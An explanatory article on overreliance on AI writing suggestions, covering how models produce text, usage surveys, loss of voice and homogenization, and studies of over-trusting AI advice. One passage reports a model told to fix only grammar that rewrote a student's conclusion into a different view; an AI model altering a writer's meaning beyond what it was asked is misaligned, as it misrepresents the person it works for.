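# Overreliance on AI writing suggestions and the loss of individual voice

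## Writing suggestions and what it means to rely on them too much

A writing suggestion is anything an AI assistant offers someone who is writing, such as the next few words, a question to answer, an outline, a rewritten sentence or a complete draft. Email programs, phone keyboards, word processors and chatbots like ChatGPT all offer them. For many people, suggestions make writing faster, or make it possible to write in a second language at all. But some people come to rely on them even when they no longer help. In one user study, some writers kept asking for the next suggestion. When people rely on suggestions too much, their writing may become cluttered, stop sounding like them, or start to resemble everyone else's.

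Researchers usually call the problem overreliance. The term comes from studies of decision-making, where it means accepting AI advice that is wrong. A letter or an essay seldom has one right answer, so relying "too much" on AI is harder to define in writing.

### How a model produces a suggestion

Nearly all current assistants run on a language model, a program that calculates how a text is likely to continue. *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation* (Lehmann, Markert and colleagues, 2022) describes such models as probability distributions over text, typically trained to predict the next word. For example, a tenant writing to her landlord might type "The heating has been off since Sunday and". The model assigns a probability to every word that could follow, such as 20% to "we", 15% to "I" and 4% to "my" (these figures are invented). The program picks one word, often by a weighted draw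 among the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. An eight-word suggestion takes about eight rounds, though the model actually works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

A chatbot works the same way, except that it continues the writer's request and any text pasted in with it. Developers train the model further on examples of good replies, so that a likely continuation of "make this more polite" is a more polite version of that text.

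The model works only from the words on the page, the request, and any notes or earlier messages that the product adds. If the tenant's daughter is doing her homework in a coat, no suggestion can mention it until the tenant does. The model is also more likely to suggest common phrases. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its words, each calculated from the words before it. "We would appreciate a prompt repair", which thousands of people have put in such letters, is therefore much more likely than "My daughter does her homework in a coat", a detail true of one household, though the second is the better sentence. Models start with this tendency, but training and settings can push them towards less usual wording.

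### The forms of help

Suppose the tenant's full sentence is "The heating has been off since Sunday and my daughter does her homework in a coat." An assistant could help with it in at least four ways.

| Form | What the writer gets | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Inline suggestion | Proposed words at the cursor, which one key or tap accepts | After "since Sunday and": "we would appreciate a prompt repair." |
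| Scaffold | Questions, key points or a structure; the wording stays with the writer | "What has the cold stopped you doing? By what day do you need the repair?" |
| Rewrite | A new version of the writer's own words | "The heating has been out of order since Sunday, causing considerable inconvenience to my family." |
| Full draft | A complete text from a short request | "Dear Mr Hale, I hope this message finds you well. I am writing to report a fault with the heating…" |

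The rewrite and the full draft are direct answers, meaning finished prose the tenant could send as is. Products already covered much of this range before ChatGPT. Lehmann and colleagues contrast two Google features for email. Smart Compose completes the sentence the user is typing, and the user is still the main writer. Smart Reply offers three short ready answers, and the user mostly chooses among them.

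A scaffold leaves the wording to the writer but still supplies ideas. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) asked people to retell the end of an O. Henry story from the point of view of Jimmy, a policeman who finds that his old friend is a wanted man. Their scaffold listed five stages, from Jimmy's arrival to his lasting feelings, and suggested focusing on his conflict between friendship and duty and how he chooses "a compassionate yet responsible path". A participant could write every word unaided and still adopt that reading of the story.

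People use most of these forms when they can choose freely. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave 55 people a chatbot to use however they liked for an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Some asked it to suggest ideas, expand points they had already written, or review their work. Others wrote a first paragraph and had the chatbot finish, or had it write the whole essay. Of the 55, 28 took less than 40% of their text from the chatbot, and 12 refused to let it generate any of the essay.

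### How common it is

ChatGPT alone has more than 1 billion users, and writing is still among its leading uses, alongside practical guidance and looking for information, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). The best account of what people ask for is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which automatically sorted a large sample of conversations by topic and found that writing dominated use at work. Writing made up 40% of work-related messages, according to the HBS AI Institute's summary of the study, *Here’s What People Actually Do With ChatGPT*. About two-thirds of those writing messages asked for help with existing text, such as editing, critique or a summary, rather than a new draft. In September 2026, writing was still more common in work messages than in others, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which excludes accounts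 that organizations manage.

Surveys give lower numbers than the talk about AI might suggest, at least for the general public. In February 2026 about half of US adults used chatbots and about a quarter did so daily, as Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people; 38% of employed adults used them for tasks at work. Questions about writing in particular get smaller shares:

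- In a University of Iowa (2026) poll from November 2025, 33.3% of 1,002 US respondents had used AI in the past year to rewrite or polish emails or documents, and 19.7% to draft materials for work.
- In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April survey, 24% had used it to draft or proofread something and 20% to write an email to someone. Another 52% said they would not consider using it for an email.
- Fuqua and Townsend (2026), in *How Often Does the Public Use AI for Humanities Tasks?*, report that fewer than half of Americans used AI for any one of the tasks in a January survey, among them writing and revising.

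Students use generative AI far more than the public does. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the UK in December 2025 and found that 94% had used it to help with assessed work. Their uses varied widely: 39% had used it to structure their thoughts, 25% had edited generated text before putting it into their work, and 12% had included generated text directly, up from 3% two years earlier.

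Instead of asking people, researchers can look for traces in published text. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, started from 379 words that became much more frequent after ChatGPT's release, such as "delves", "potential" and even "these". They projected each word's 2018–2022 trend forward to estimate how often it would appear in papers that no model had touched. In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against a projected 33%. If $q$ is the observed share, $p$ the projected one and $\beta$ the share of abstracts with some help from a model, then even if every assisted abstract contained the word,

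$$\beta \ge \frac{q-p}{1-p} = \frac{0.50-0.33}{1-0.33} \approx 0.25.$$

A single word therefore gives a lower bound of about 25%. Holzwarth and colleagues repeated the calculation with sets of marker words, counting a text if it contained any word in the set, and used the highest statistically stable lower bound as their estimate. On simulated data, the method came within two percentage points of the true value. For full papers, the estimate was 89% in December 2025.

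That figure is the share of papers with signs of AI assistance anywhere, not the share of text that a model wrote, so one edited section could be enough for a paper to count. In passages of equal length, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. The estimate also assumes that human vocabulary would have continued its earlier trends. But scientists who read a lot of model prose may have picked up its typical words, and others now avoid those words on purpose.

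The available estimates for writing outside science are older and measure the share of text instead. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) attributes to language models roughly 18% of the text in financial consumer complaints by late 2024, up to 24% in corporate press releases and nearly 14% in United Nations press releases.

### Three harms that people run together

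These figures don't measure whether the help harmed anyone. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) argues that research has counted users well enough but has paid too little attention to the qualitatively different ways people rely on a model. One difficulty is that complaints about assisted writing mix up three things.

A single text is cluttered when it contains more than its purpose needs. Voice means the habits of wording, rhythm, stance and detail that let a reader tell one person's writing from another's, and a single writer can lose it. Homogenization means that texts by different writers become more alike, so it can only be seen by comparing texts.

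An invented case shows how they can occur separately. Rosa, a tenant, would have written this unaided: "The heating has been off since Sunday and my daughter does her homework in a coat. Send someone before Friday." Amir, who lives upstairs, has the same problem but writes much more stiffly.

Suppose first that Rosa's assistant only asks questions, and she keeps her answer to every one: "The heating has been off since Sunday and my daughter does her homework in a coat. It's her brother's coat. The boiler man came in March and finished our biscuits. The lift is another story. Send someone before Friday." The landlord has to hunt through the clutter for the request, but the voice is unmistakably Rosa's, and Amir would never have written this.

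Rosa might accept this rewrite of her letter: "The flat has had no heating since Sunday. Please arrange a repair by Friday." It no longer sounds like her. Clutter isn't the problem, since the rewrite is shorter than her own version. Amir might ask his assistant to make his letter more casual, and send a breezy note with two jokes. Both letters have lost their writer's voice, yet they differ from each other as much as the originals would have.

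Finally, suppose Rosa and Amir both ask for a scaffold and get the same three points: the date the heating failed, the repair deadline in the lease, and a request for a week's rent back. Rosa writes, "The heating has been off since Sunday and my daughter does her homework in a coat. The lease gives you three days. I want a week's rent back." Amir writes, "I regret to report that the radiators have been cold since Sunday, to the distress of my mother. The lease, as I read it, allows three days for repairs. I would respectfully request the return of one week's rent." Anyone who knows them could tell who wrote which, and both letters are concise. Without the scaffold, Rosa would have asked only for a repair and Amir would have offered to find a plumber himself. The scaffold homogenized their letters by leading them to make the same case in the same order.

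Each harm therefore requires different evidence. A reader can find clutter in a single letter, but to detect a loss of voice they also need other things that Rosa wrote without help. To detect homogenization, they need letters from many tenants, some written with AI suggestions and some without. An experiment that finds one of these harms does not by itself establish the others.

In practice they often occur together, because a phrase that is likely for Rosa is likely for Amir too. The result is usually formulaic text, with predictable phrases and structures that many writers could have produced. But convergence is not always a loss for the people converging. Before 2023, Holzwarth and colleagues' marker words were much rarer in papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers. By 2025 they were almost as frequent there as in papers from English-speaking countries.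 The vocabulary has become more uniform, but some of those scientists have presumably overcome a language barrier that used to count against them.

### Adoption, and when it becomes overreliance

Welzel and Vincent distinguish adoption, which can be measured, from overreliance, which is a judgement. A writer adopts a suggestion when its wording, structure, meaning or tone carries over into their text. Adoption can be large or small, and by itself it is neither good nor bad. They reserve the term "overreliance" for cases where somebody has shown harm. In writing, overreliance means using AI help beyond what serves the writer's purpose.

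Welzel and Vincent's experiment shows how to measure adoption when nobody copies outright. Each of 47 participants wrote two short pieces about the O. Henry story, one with an AI suggestion on the screen and one without. Every piece was then compared with the suggestion for that task, even if the writer had not seen it, because two texts about the same story will share some words anyway. One measure was the number of distinct words the two texts shared, divided by the number of distinct words in both texts combined. It averaged 0.108 for pieces written with the suggestion and 0.093 for those written without it. Sentence structure and sentiment also moved towards the suggestion, but similarity in overall meaning rose too little to rule out chance. The shifts were modest, and the study was small and exploratory and did not test whether the writing got worse.

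Adoption becomes a concern, in Welzel and Vincent's account, under three conditions, which they do not present as a complete list.

Writers may be unaware of how much the AI has shaped their text. Of the 37 participants who said they had used the suggestion, 22 said it gave them direction and only 10 mentioned wording or paraphrase, although measured word overlap had gone up across the group. This only hints that people take more wording than they notice, because the study did not compare each person's account with their own overlap score.

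Adopting a suggestion may also defeat the purpose of the task. If a teacher sets an essay to make students reason for themselves, a borrowed argument doesn't serve that purpose, however good it is. The same behaviour can be fine in another class. Stephenson and Armstrong point out that universities now encourage or require AI in some assessments.

AI revisions may also misrepresent what the writer thinks. Abdulhai and colleagues had language models revise student essays from 2021. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku, an Anthropic model, was instructed to correct only the grammar, but it dropped the "perhaps" and said the country was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages". This turned a doubt about whether to adopt the cars into a plan for adopting them. A student who handed that in would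 be presenting as her own a view she had not expressed.

Where none of this applies, heavy adoption may be exactly what the writer wants. Lehmann and colleagues cite an earlier study in which suggestions led people to use more standard phrases in business email. Much business email is better for them, because the reader finds the request where requests usually are. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* notes that conventional academic prose is often the barrier for multilingual students and students with writing-related disabilities, and a model lowers it. Rosa, too, might prefer the flat two-sentence letter because it will look better to a housing tribunal. If she knows what she has taken and agrees with every word, she has adopted the whole text without relying on it too much. The same style would not suit a thank-you note to the neighbour who lent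 her a heater.

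## A study in which some writers kept asking for the next suggestion

The writers who kept asking for the next suggestion took part in an online study about software design. Software designers often work from user scenarios, which are short accounts of who will use a program, what that person's day looks like, what goes wrong and what would help. Specialists usually write them, and the researchers wanted to know whether other people could write useful ones with help from a language model. They noticed the overreliance, which was not one of their research questions, when they went through the texts and the logs.

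Sixty people took part through Prolific, a service that finds participants for online research. Half were user-experience (UX) experts, who work out what people need from a product. The other half, the laypeople, had jobs such as teaching, nursing and software testing, and described their own work. The experts described someone else's needs, such as a colleague's, and often had to make the person up. So the two groups differed in their task as well as their training.

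The researchers gave about a third of each group no AI suggestions, a third a zero-shot assistant and a third a few-shot assistant. The zero-shot model got instructions but no worked examples, while the few-shot model also got ten sample scenarios with comments, which the program sent with every request. People without suggestions used the same editor and could save, see a bare completeness percentage, and preview how a second model would turn their text into a list of software functions.

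The suggestions came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired that model from its own platforms on 28 October 2025, so nobody can now repeat the study there in its original form.

### One more question, one more paragraph

The assistant appeared in a corner of the editor and made suggestions only when the writer clicked "Help with story." The button sent the current text to the model, which returned a suggestion of under 300 characters, usually a question or two. The researchers designed these suggestions as scaffolds to prompt reflection and deliberately avoided ready-made text. For example, someone who had described a job and its tools might get a question about what was difficult in the job. The assistant had no reply box, so writers could answer only in the scenario itself. When they added a passage and clicked again, the model received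 the longer text and returned another suggestion based on it.

One UX expert recorded their screen while working this way. After writing down the basic facts about a web developer with a government contract, they asked the assistant for help. It suggested describing the developer's role and daily routine. The expert did so while thinking aloud, apparently drawing on their own past work as a developer, and then asked for another suggestion. The finished scenario ranked sixth of the 60.

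The researchers published their prompts, the instructions that the model received with each request. The prompts list seven topics: the writer's job, daily routine, responsibilities, tools, collaborators, difficulties and goals. The model was to raise one at a time and "show the next logical step". No instruction covers what to do once a writer has dealt with all seven. Several instructions ask for detail. For example, the model was to aim for "a comprehensive narrative" and remind writers that "the more detailed and concrete their scenario is, the better". Only one guideline warns against too much detail about "every little aspect".

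To see how much the suggestions shaped the texts, the researchers compared every suggestion with the finished scenarios and with earlier versions in the logs. They counted a suggestion as an influence if the writer added a related passage directly after it. They found 105 such influences, in the work of 31 of the 40 people who had an AI assistant. Some people used the assistant mainly to get started, while others used it throughout.

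That is reasonable evidence that the questions steered what people wrote about, but it has no baseline. A teacher who writes about grading after being asked about her difficulties might have written about grading anyway. Welzel and Vincent addressed this problem by also comparing each suggestion with texts by writers who had not seen it. This study made no such comparison, and the researchers say their design cannot show how the scenarios would have turned out without the assistant. The count also averages about 3.4 passages for each of the 31 writers, which doesn't suggest constant use, though a few writers may have asked all the time.

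### Better scenarios for many of the writers

Two members of the researchers' laboratory scored every scenario from 0 to 100 on each of 24 questions from an existing checklist. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.797, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The ranges in the comparison of the three kinds of help below come from the published standard errors, corrected for making three comparisons at once.

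| Comparison | Difference in average rating | p-value | Plausible range for the true difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot help over none | 16.57 points | 0.040 | 0.6 to 32.5 |
| Few-shot help over none | 4.84 points | 0.746 | −11 to 21 |
| Zero-shot over few-shot help | 11.73 points | 0.195 | −4 to 28 |

(The paper gives 60 participants, but its list of scenarios has 61 entries, and these statistics fit 61 texts.)

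A p-value of 0.040 means a gap this large would appear about 4% of the time if zero-shot help made no difference. So the zero-shot assistant probably did help, by an amount that could be trivial or very large. The researchers call the result preliminary. They also report a much smaller p-value, 0.0018, for an overall test of the assistant's effect, but they ran that test with a function that doesn't suit their design. R Documentation's *A robust two-way mixed ANOVA using trimmed means* describes the function as meant for one factor that varies between people and one that varies within the same person, whereas both factors here, expertise and type of assistant, varied between people. The 0.040 comes from a separate test that doesn't depend on the overall one.

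Eight of the ten best scenarios came from people with an AI assistant. Two-thirds of all participants had one, so this is only slightly more than the six or seven expected by chance. Likewise, 21 of the top 25 came from people with AI help, compared with about 17 expected by chance.

The benefit is easier to see in the texts. People without suggestions often skipped their daily routine and difficulties and went straight from a job title to a list of wishes. One insurance adjuster asked for two new software modules without saying what was wrong with the current ones. A remote science teacher with the zero-shot assistant described her working day and named the tasks that filled it, such as writing rubrics, transferring grades and matching lessons to official standards. Just finding extra activities for each lesson took "an incredible amount of time". A designer can use these details, and the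 raters ranked her text fourth. Most participants used the assistant at the beginning, and some said they liked how it got them started. A freelance transcriptionist "did not even know where to begin" without it.

The few-shot result is harder to interpret. The range in the table is wide enough that few-shot suggestions could have helped, made no difference or done some harm. The researchers noticed that these suggestions were often more specific and sometimes pushed people into adding minor details. One asked the writer to imagine an ideal platform combining project management, communication and design review, which invites people to invent a product when the task was to describe a need. The researchers suspect their examples, which were mostly finished scenarios from the web rather than half-written drafts with a good next step. In the one they print, a photographer wants an "all-in-one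 solution" for client records, editing and social media, so the model was learning from a list of desired features. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025) gives some support to the idea that examples can backfire. It found that too many examples made certain models worse at classifying software requirements, though that task is very different from coaching a writer.

Ten experts had the few-shot assistant. Three of them finished in the top ten and three in the bottom nine. One wrote the best scenario overall, with 99.44 points, and another wrote the worst, with 22.10.

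### Replies to a question the reader never sees

Some participants replied to the assistant as if they were chatting with it, and their replies stayed in the finished text. When the assistant asked whether the writer's firm had tried any digital tools, one participant wrote "Yes there is an app that every department can log on to" in the scenario. Another began passage after passage with "Okay", each time after a suggestion. Two participants signed off with lines such as "I think that is all". Both had only one or two years' experience with AI, and one was the transcriptionist who had not known where to begin.

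A designer who reads the scenario later doesn't see the questions the writer was answering. A software engineer wrote that "it should be twice a day", and a reader would need the log to know that this answers a question about how often a program should send reminders. The raters still ranked that scenario eighth, with 95.07 points, so a stray reply did not necessarily spoil the rest.

The researchers found this behaviour odd, since the editor and the assistant were clearly separate on the screen. They also write that they explicitly instructed the model not to address users directly, but their published prompt includes the instruction "Always address the user directly". The model followed it, opening suggestions with phrases like "Great progress so far!" and going on to "Could you describe". People tend to answer friendly questions, and that seems a better explanation than inexperience with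 AI. Nobody has tested the same assistant with impersonal wording, such as "Still missing: how often the reminders should come", which would give writers no question to answer.

These replies also fit poorly with the idea that AI help makes people sound like machines. One participant left "For now i think we are good" in the text, which sounds like somebody talking. The writer's voice is intact, but the text is missing the other half of the conversation.

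### The score that stalled near 95%

A third button estimated how complete the scenario was, as a percentage, and added a short summary of possible improvements. The researchers say they never communicated or encouraged reaching 100% as a goal. But one of the prompts has the assistant recommend the button as a way to check progress and get directions for completing the text. Several people tried to reach 100%, which is an obvious target even if no one states it.

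The writers couldn't reach a score of 100%, because however much they added, the model made another small suggestion. A quantum chemist among the laypeople found the score helpful at first. Near 95%, though, the suggestions seemed trivial and did little for the text, and the chemist hit the editor's character limit before reaching 100%. This did no visible harm, since the raters ranked that scenario third.

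The UX expert who finished last had a similar start. Their scenario, about a software engineer, already covered the role, routine, problem and difficulties at work. They kept improving it with the assistant until they hit the character limit, then kept using the suggestions anyway. The researchers judged that the scenario had become overly complex, and it got 22.10 points.

The researchers think the assistant set off a cycle of excessive detailing, but the ratings can't confirm that the added detail ruined a decent text, because nobody scored the earlier versions. Only two of the 24 checklist questions are directly about excess, one about length and one about using "just enough details", so a text that was merely too long could still have scored well. The raters must have marked this one down on almost everything. Clutter may have caused that indirectly, by burying the point, or the scenario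 may have been weak from the start.

A score like this could be expected to stall, since the researchers describe it as an estimate that could vary from one request to the next, and other studies find that models judge inconsistently. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three models judge the same material three times with identical settings. When picking the better of two chatbot conversations, the most consistent model reached the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) adds that models' ratings cluster near the top of the scale, so even small fluctuations matter. If the completeness score behaved similarly, a writer's change from 94% to 96%, or back, may have been random variation.

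Some models also rarely judge a text to be finished, even when the prompt allows it. *Help Me Write a Story* (Rashkin, Clark and colleagues, 2025) collected feedback from eight older models on about 1,300 very short stories. A quarter were originals, and the researchers had deliberately damaged the rest, for example by deleting a sentence. Every prompt told the model to call the story "perfect as-is" if it found no problems. The Gemini and Gemma models did so less than 10% of the time. GPT-3.5 did so 43% of the time, but mostly for damaged stories, so it was no better at judging them. The share of "perfect as-is" verdicts doubled from 12% to 24% when the prompt included two examples, one of them a story marked as perfect. In the user-scenario study, every example came with at least one comment, so the few-shot model may never have been shown a text that needed no changes.

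In *The Brand War* (2026), 19 students writing in English as a foreign language under a time limit could have an AI score their draft up to five times. Eight stopped after the first score, and only three used all five. Average scores rose from about 66 on the first attempt to about 80 on the last two, but that mostly compares the whole class with the three students who kept going. The average student gained 3.7 points between the first and last attempts, and some lost a few points on drafts that had hardly changed. Because the same AI gave all the scores, the gains show that students learned to raise its scores, but not whether a teacher would have seen an improvement.

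### Advice that only added

One participant pointed out that the assistant had never suggested removing anything. The researchers agree and call this a significant drawback. Even a successful scenario could suffer from it. A UX expert whose scenario described a social media manager said the zero-shot assistant "helped me build on the story step by step", and according to the logs, the expert wrote several passages right after a suggestion. Both raters gave the scenario high marks for nearly everything but thought it was too long.

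The model may be part of the reason. Santagata and De Nobili (2024), in *More is More*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind this assistant, to make any changes needed to improve a soup. When the recipe had 5 or 15 ingredients, it proposed additions every time. With 30, 93% of its answers still proposed only additions. It regularly removed something only when there were 50 ingredients, and even then it usually added something else.

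But the same model behaved differently with prose. When Santagata and De Nobili asked it to improve a summary, it shortened the text about 60% of the time, whether the summary was supposedly its own or someone else's. So it could cut, but the prompts in the user-scenario study didn't include an instruction to do so. They included instructions to raise missing topics and encourage detail, and the closest they came to editing was a suggestion to "refine or rephrase unclear sentences". We can't tell from the data whether the model or the instructions mattered more, but the instructions seem the more likely cause, and they would be easy to change.

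Writers are unlikely to compensate on their own for an assistant that only asks for more. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (2021) reports eight experiments in which people looked for things to add by default. They were less likely to notice a helpful removal when the task didn't remind them that they could remove things, or when they had more on their minds. Someone writing an unfamiliar kind of text with such an assistant is in much the same position.

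### The warning about "robotic" writing

The researchers report that some participants came to rely so fully on the suggestions that they sometimes kept calling up the assistant before continuing. They warn that this may make scenarios more cluttered and "robotic", less realistic and less individual. They propose better explanations, conversation memory and suggestions that build on earlier ones as possible remedies, but they did not test any of these.

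The researchers saw the dependence in the logs, but they set no threshold for constant use and don't say how many people reached it. They mention the loss of individuality only as a caution. Each participant wrote a single scenario, so there was no unassisted writing by the same person to compare it with, and the researchers did not measure how similar the scenarios were to one another. The checklist does include whether a scenario uses "the characters' language", but that item is about whether the person described sounds believable, and the experts were usually describing somebody else.

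The researchers rejected submissions that seemed to come from outside tools such as ChatGPT, judging by pasted text and formatting typical of those tools, sometimes without definite proof. This was sensible for a study of their own assistant, but it probably excluded the people most willing to let a model do the writing.

Highly rated scenarios could also lack individuality. The winning scenario, which an expert wrote with the few-shot assistant, follows a first-year student called Mary who needs a flat in a new city and worries about scams and high fees. The researchers call its challenges and goals "rather shallow and exchangeable", and prefer the science teacher's account for its detail. But experts also wrote stock characters without AI suggestions. One invented a stressed investment banker whose spouse stays home with the children, and most of the experts' scenarios were about men in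 technology jobs. Some of the sameness probably came from asking people to imagine a typical user.

Writing without suggestions did not guarantee a useful text either. One layperson who had no suggestions, and who works from home on a laptop and a smartphone, asked for software that "has no bugs" and wondered whether it would "actually make me more productive". The text came 57th, and the researchers thought it offered an authentic perspective but almost no information.

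## Why people follow AI advice too readily

The user-scenario study did not define how much reliance on the assistant is too much. Researchers who study decisions can define overreliance because the advice they test is either right or wrong. If an AI program wrongly labels a scan as clear, for example, they can count how often people accept the label. Most of what psychologists know about overreliance comes from experiments of this kind.

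### How to measure it

The usual measure is the overreliance rate:

$$\text{overreliance rate}=\frac{\text{wrong AI advice accepted}}{\text{wrong AI advice given}}$$

People also make the opposite error, underreliance, when they reject correct advice. The underreliance rate is the share of correct advice that they reject.

In an invented example, Nadia works for a housing association and marks 100 repair requests as urgent or routine. She first decides alone, then sees an AI's label and can change her mind.

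| | Nadia's first answer is right | Nadia's first answer is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label is right | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| AI label is wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |

Nadia alone would get 76 requests right, and the AI alone would get 80. They disagree about 20 requests. She switches to the AI's label for 15 of these, correctly in 10 cases and wrongly in 5, and ends up with 81 right answers. Overall, she accepts 17 of the AI's 20 wrong labels, an overreliance rate of 85%, and rejects 2 of its 80 right ones, or 2.5%.

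The 85% is less alarming than it sounds, because Nadia had already made 12 of those 17 mistakes before she saw the label. If she had ignored the AI, her overreliance rate would still have been 60%, and she would have got five fewer requests right.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, avoid this problem by counting only the cases where the person and the AI disagree. They define the reliance level as

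$$\gamma=\Pr[a=y^{AI}\mid y^{AI}\neq y^{H}],$$

where $y^{H}$ is the person's own answer, $y^{AI}$ is the AI's and $a$ is the final one. Nadia's level is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The standard of comparison is an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best possible use of it. If every request contained enough clues to tell whose answer was right, that person would follow the AI in 12 of the 20 disagreements, or 60%. Nadia therefore relies on it too much.

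Nadia also follows the AI in the wrong cases. The ideal decision-maker would get 88 requests right, 8 more than the AI alone. Someone who followed the AI 15 times, as Nadia did, but chose those cases perfectly would get 85. Nadia therefore loses 3 right answers by following the AI too often and another 4 by misjudging when to follow it. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the possible gain, here 8, and call the results reliance loss (3/8) and discrimination loss (4/8).

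Guo and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, with AI advice. The participants relied on the AI more than they should have, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would not have helped them much.

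### When people bother to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat accepting wrong AI advice as a choice, though not always a conscious one. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. In their account, people weigh the effort each option takes against what they stand to gain from being right, so they check when checking takes little effort or the stakes are high enough.

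In five studies with 731 people in total, participants had to find the true exit of a maze from four possibilities, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze as an explanation. A wrong route always passed through a wall, so anyone who traced the line could find the mistake.

People who saw the drawn route accepted fewer wrong answers only in 50-by-50 mazes, which were hard to solve alone. The route made no clear difference in 25-by-25 mazes, although the researchers had predicted that it would. It did not reduce overreliance in 10-by-10 mazes, which people could solve about as easily as they could check the route.

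To reduce overreliance, the explanation also had to be easy to use. When the researchers replaced the line with written directions ("left, up, right…"), people accepted as many wrong answers as those who got no explanation. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version. In a study of 114 people, overreliance was lower when a correct maze earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last study, people could give up part of their pay to get the explanation, and they gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 in medium mazes than in easy ones.

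These results fit the cost-benefit account well, except for the medium mazes in the first study. The researchers suggest that those mazes may not have been hard enough. That is plausible, but almost any failed prediction could be explained this way unless someone measures the effort beforehand.

Real AI explanations are usually harder to check than a line through a maze. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw eight answers from a fictional model, half of them wrong. The researchers prepared the answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, and varied what they showed alongside them.

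| What came with the answer | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The overreliance rates in the last column are so high partly because the questions were chosen because most people get them wrong unaided, so the differences between rows are more informative than the percentages themselves. Explanations made people agree with the AI's answer more often, whether it was right or wrong. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one.

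Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave figures of about 213 million for Brazil's population and 430 million for South America's, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Most people still accepted an answer that they could have disproved by reading the explanation carefully.

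### Making people stop and think

Designers can also interrupt people before they accept advice. Researchers call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where they include checklists and compulsory pauses before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with a simulated AI. The 199 participants looked at photos of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. In one version, the advice appeared only when they clicked a button. In another, they answered before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the advice. Other participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately, or got no advice.

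When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people accepted its choice 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time if a forcing function interrupted them. With the interruptions, they found the right ingredient 27% of the time, up from 8%. People without any AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so bad advice made people much less accurate even with the interruptions.

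When questions with right and wrong advice were counted together, people made the best replacement about a third of the time with or without the interruptions. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that these forcing functions also made people follow good advice less often, which would cancel the benefit.

People rated the systems with forcing functions, which interrupted them, as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). They also liked and trusted these systems slightly less on average, but those differences were small enough to be chance. The clearest sign of a trade-off between satisfaction and performance is that when the advice was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited most from the interruptions, but they were also the ones who liked them significantly less than immediate advice.

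Having to answer first may work better for some problems than for others. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who had to predict before seeing the AI's prediction came closer to the ideal amount of reliance, but were slightly worse at telling when the AI's answer was better.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between their three interruptions, so for decisions, having people click a button to see the AI's advice may work as well as making them wait for it. The button in the user-scenario study did not restrain every writer, perhaps because it gave them the next thing to write about rather than coming between them and an answer they had already started to form.

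A gentler way to make people question AI advice is to hedge the advice itself. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group saw plain answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of them wrong. For another group, half the answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems…". TheAI's answers were accepted 74.8% of the time in the second group, compared with 80.9% in the first, and 72.8% of the second group's final answers were correct, compared with 63.9%. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but…" had weaker effects, which could have been due to chance.

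The hedges in this experiment were unrelated to which answers were wrong, so people couldn't use them to find the mistakes. They did search the web more often after a hedged answer. Their accuracy was almost as high on the unhedged answers (73.6%) as on the hedged ones (75.7%), which may mean the hedges made them more careful in general. They were also less willing to use the system again. A group without AI got 74.2% right, mostly by searching the web, and spent less time on each question than the people with plain AI answers.

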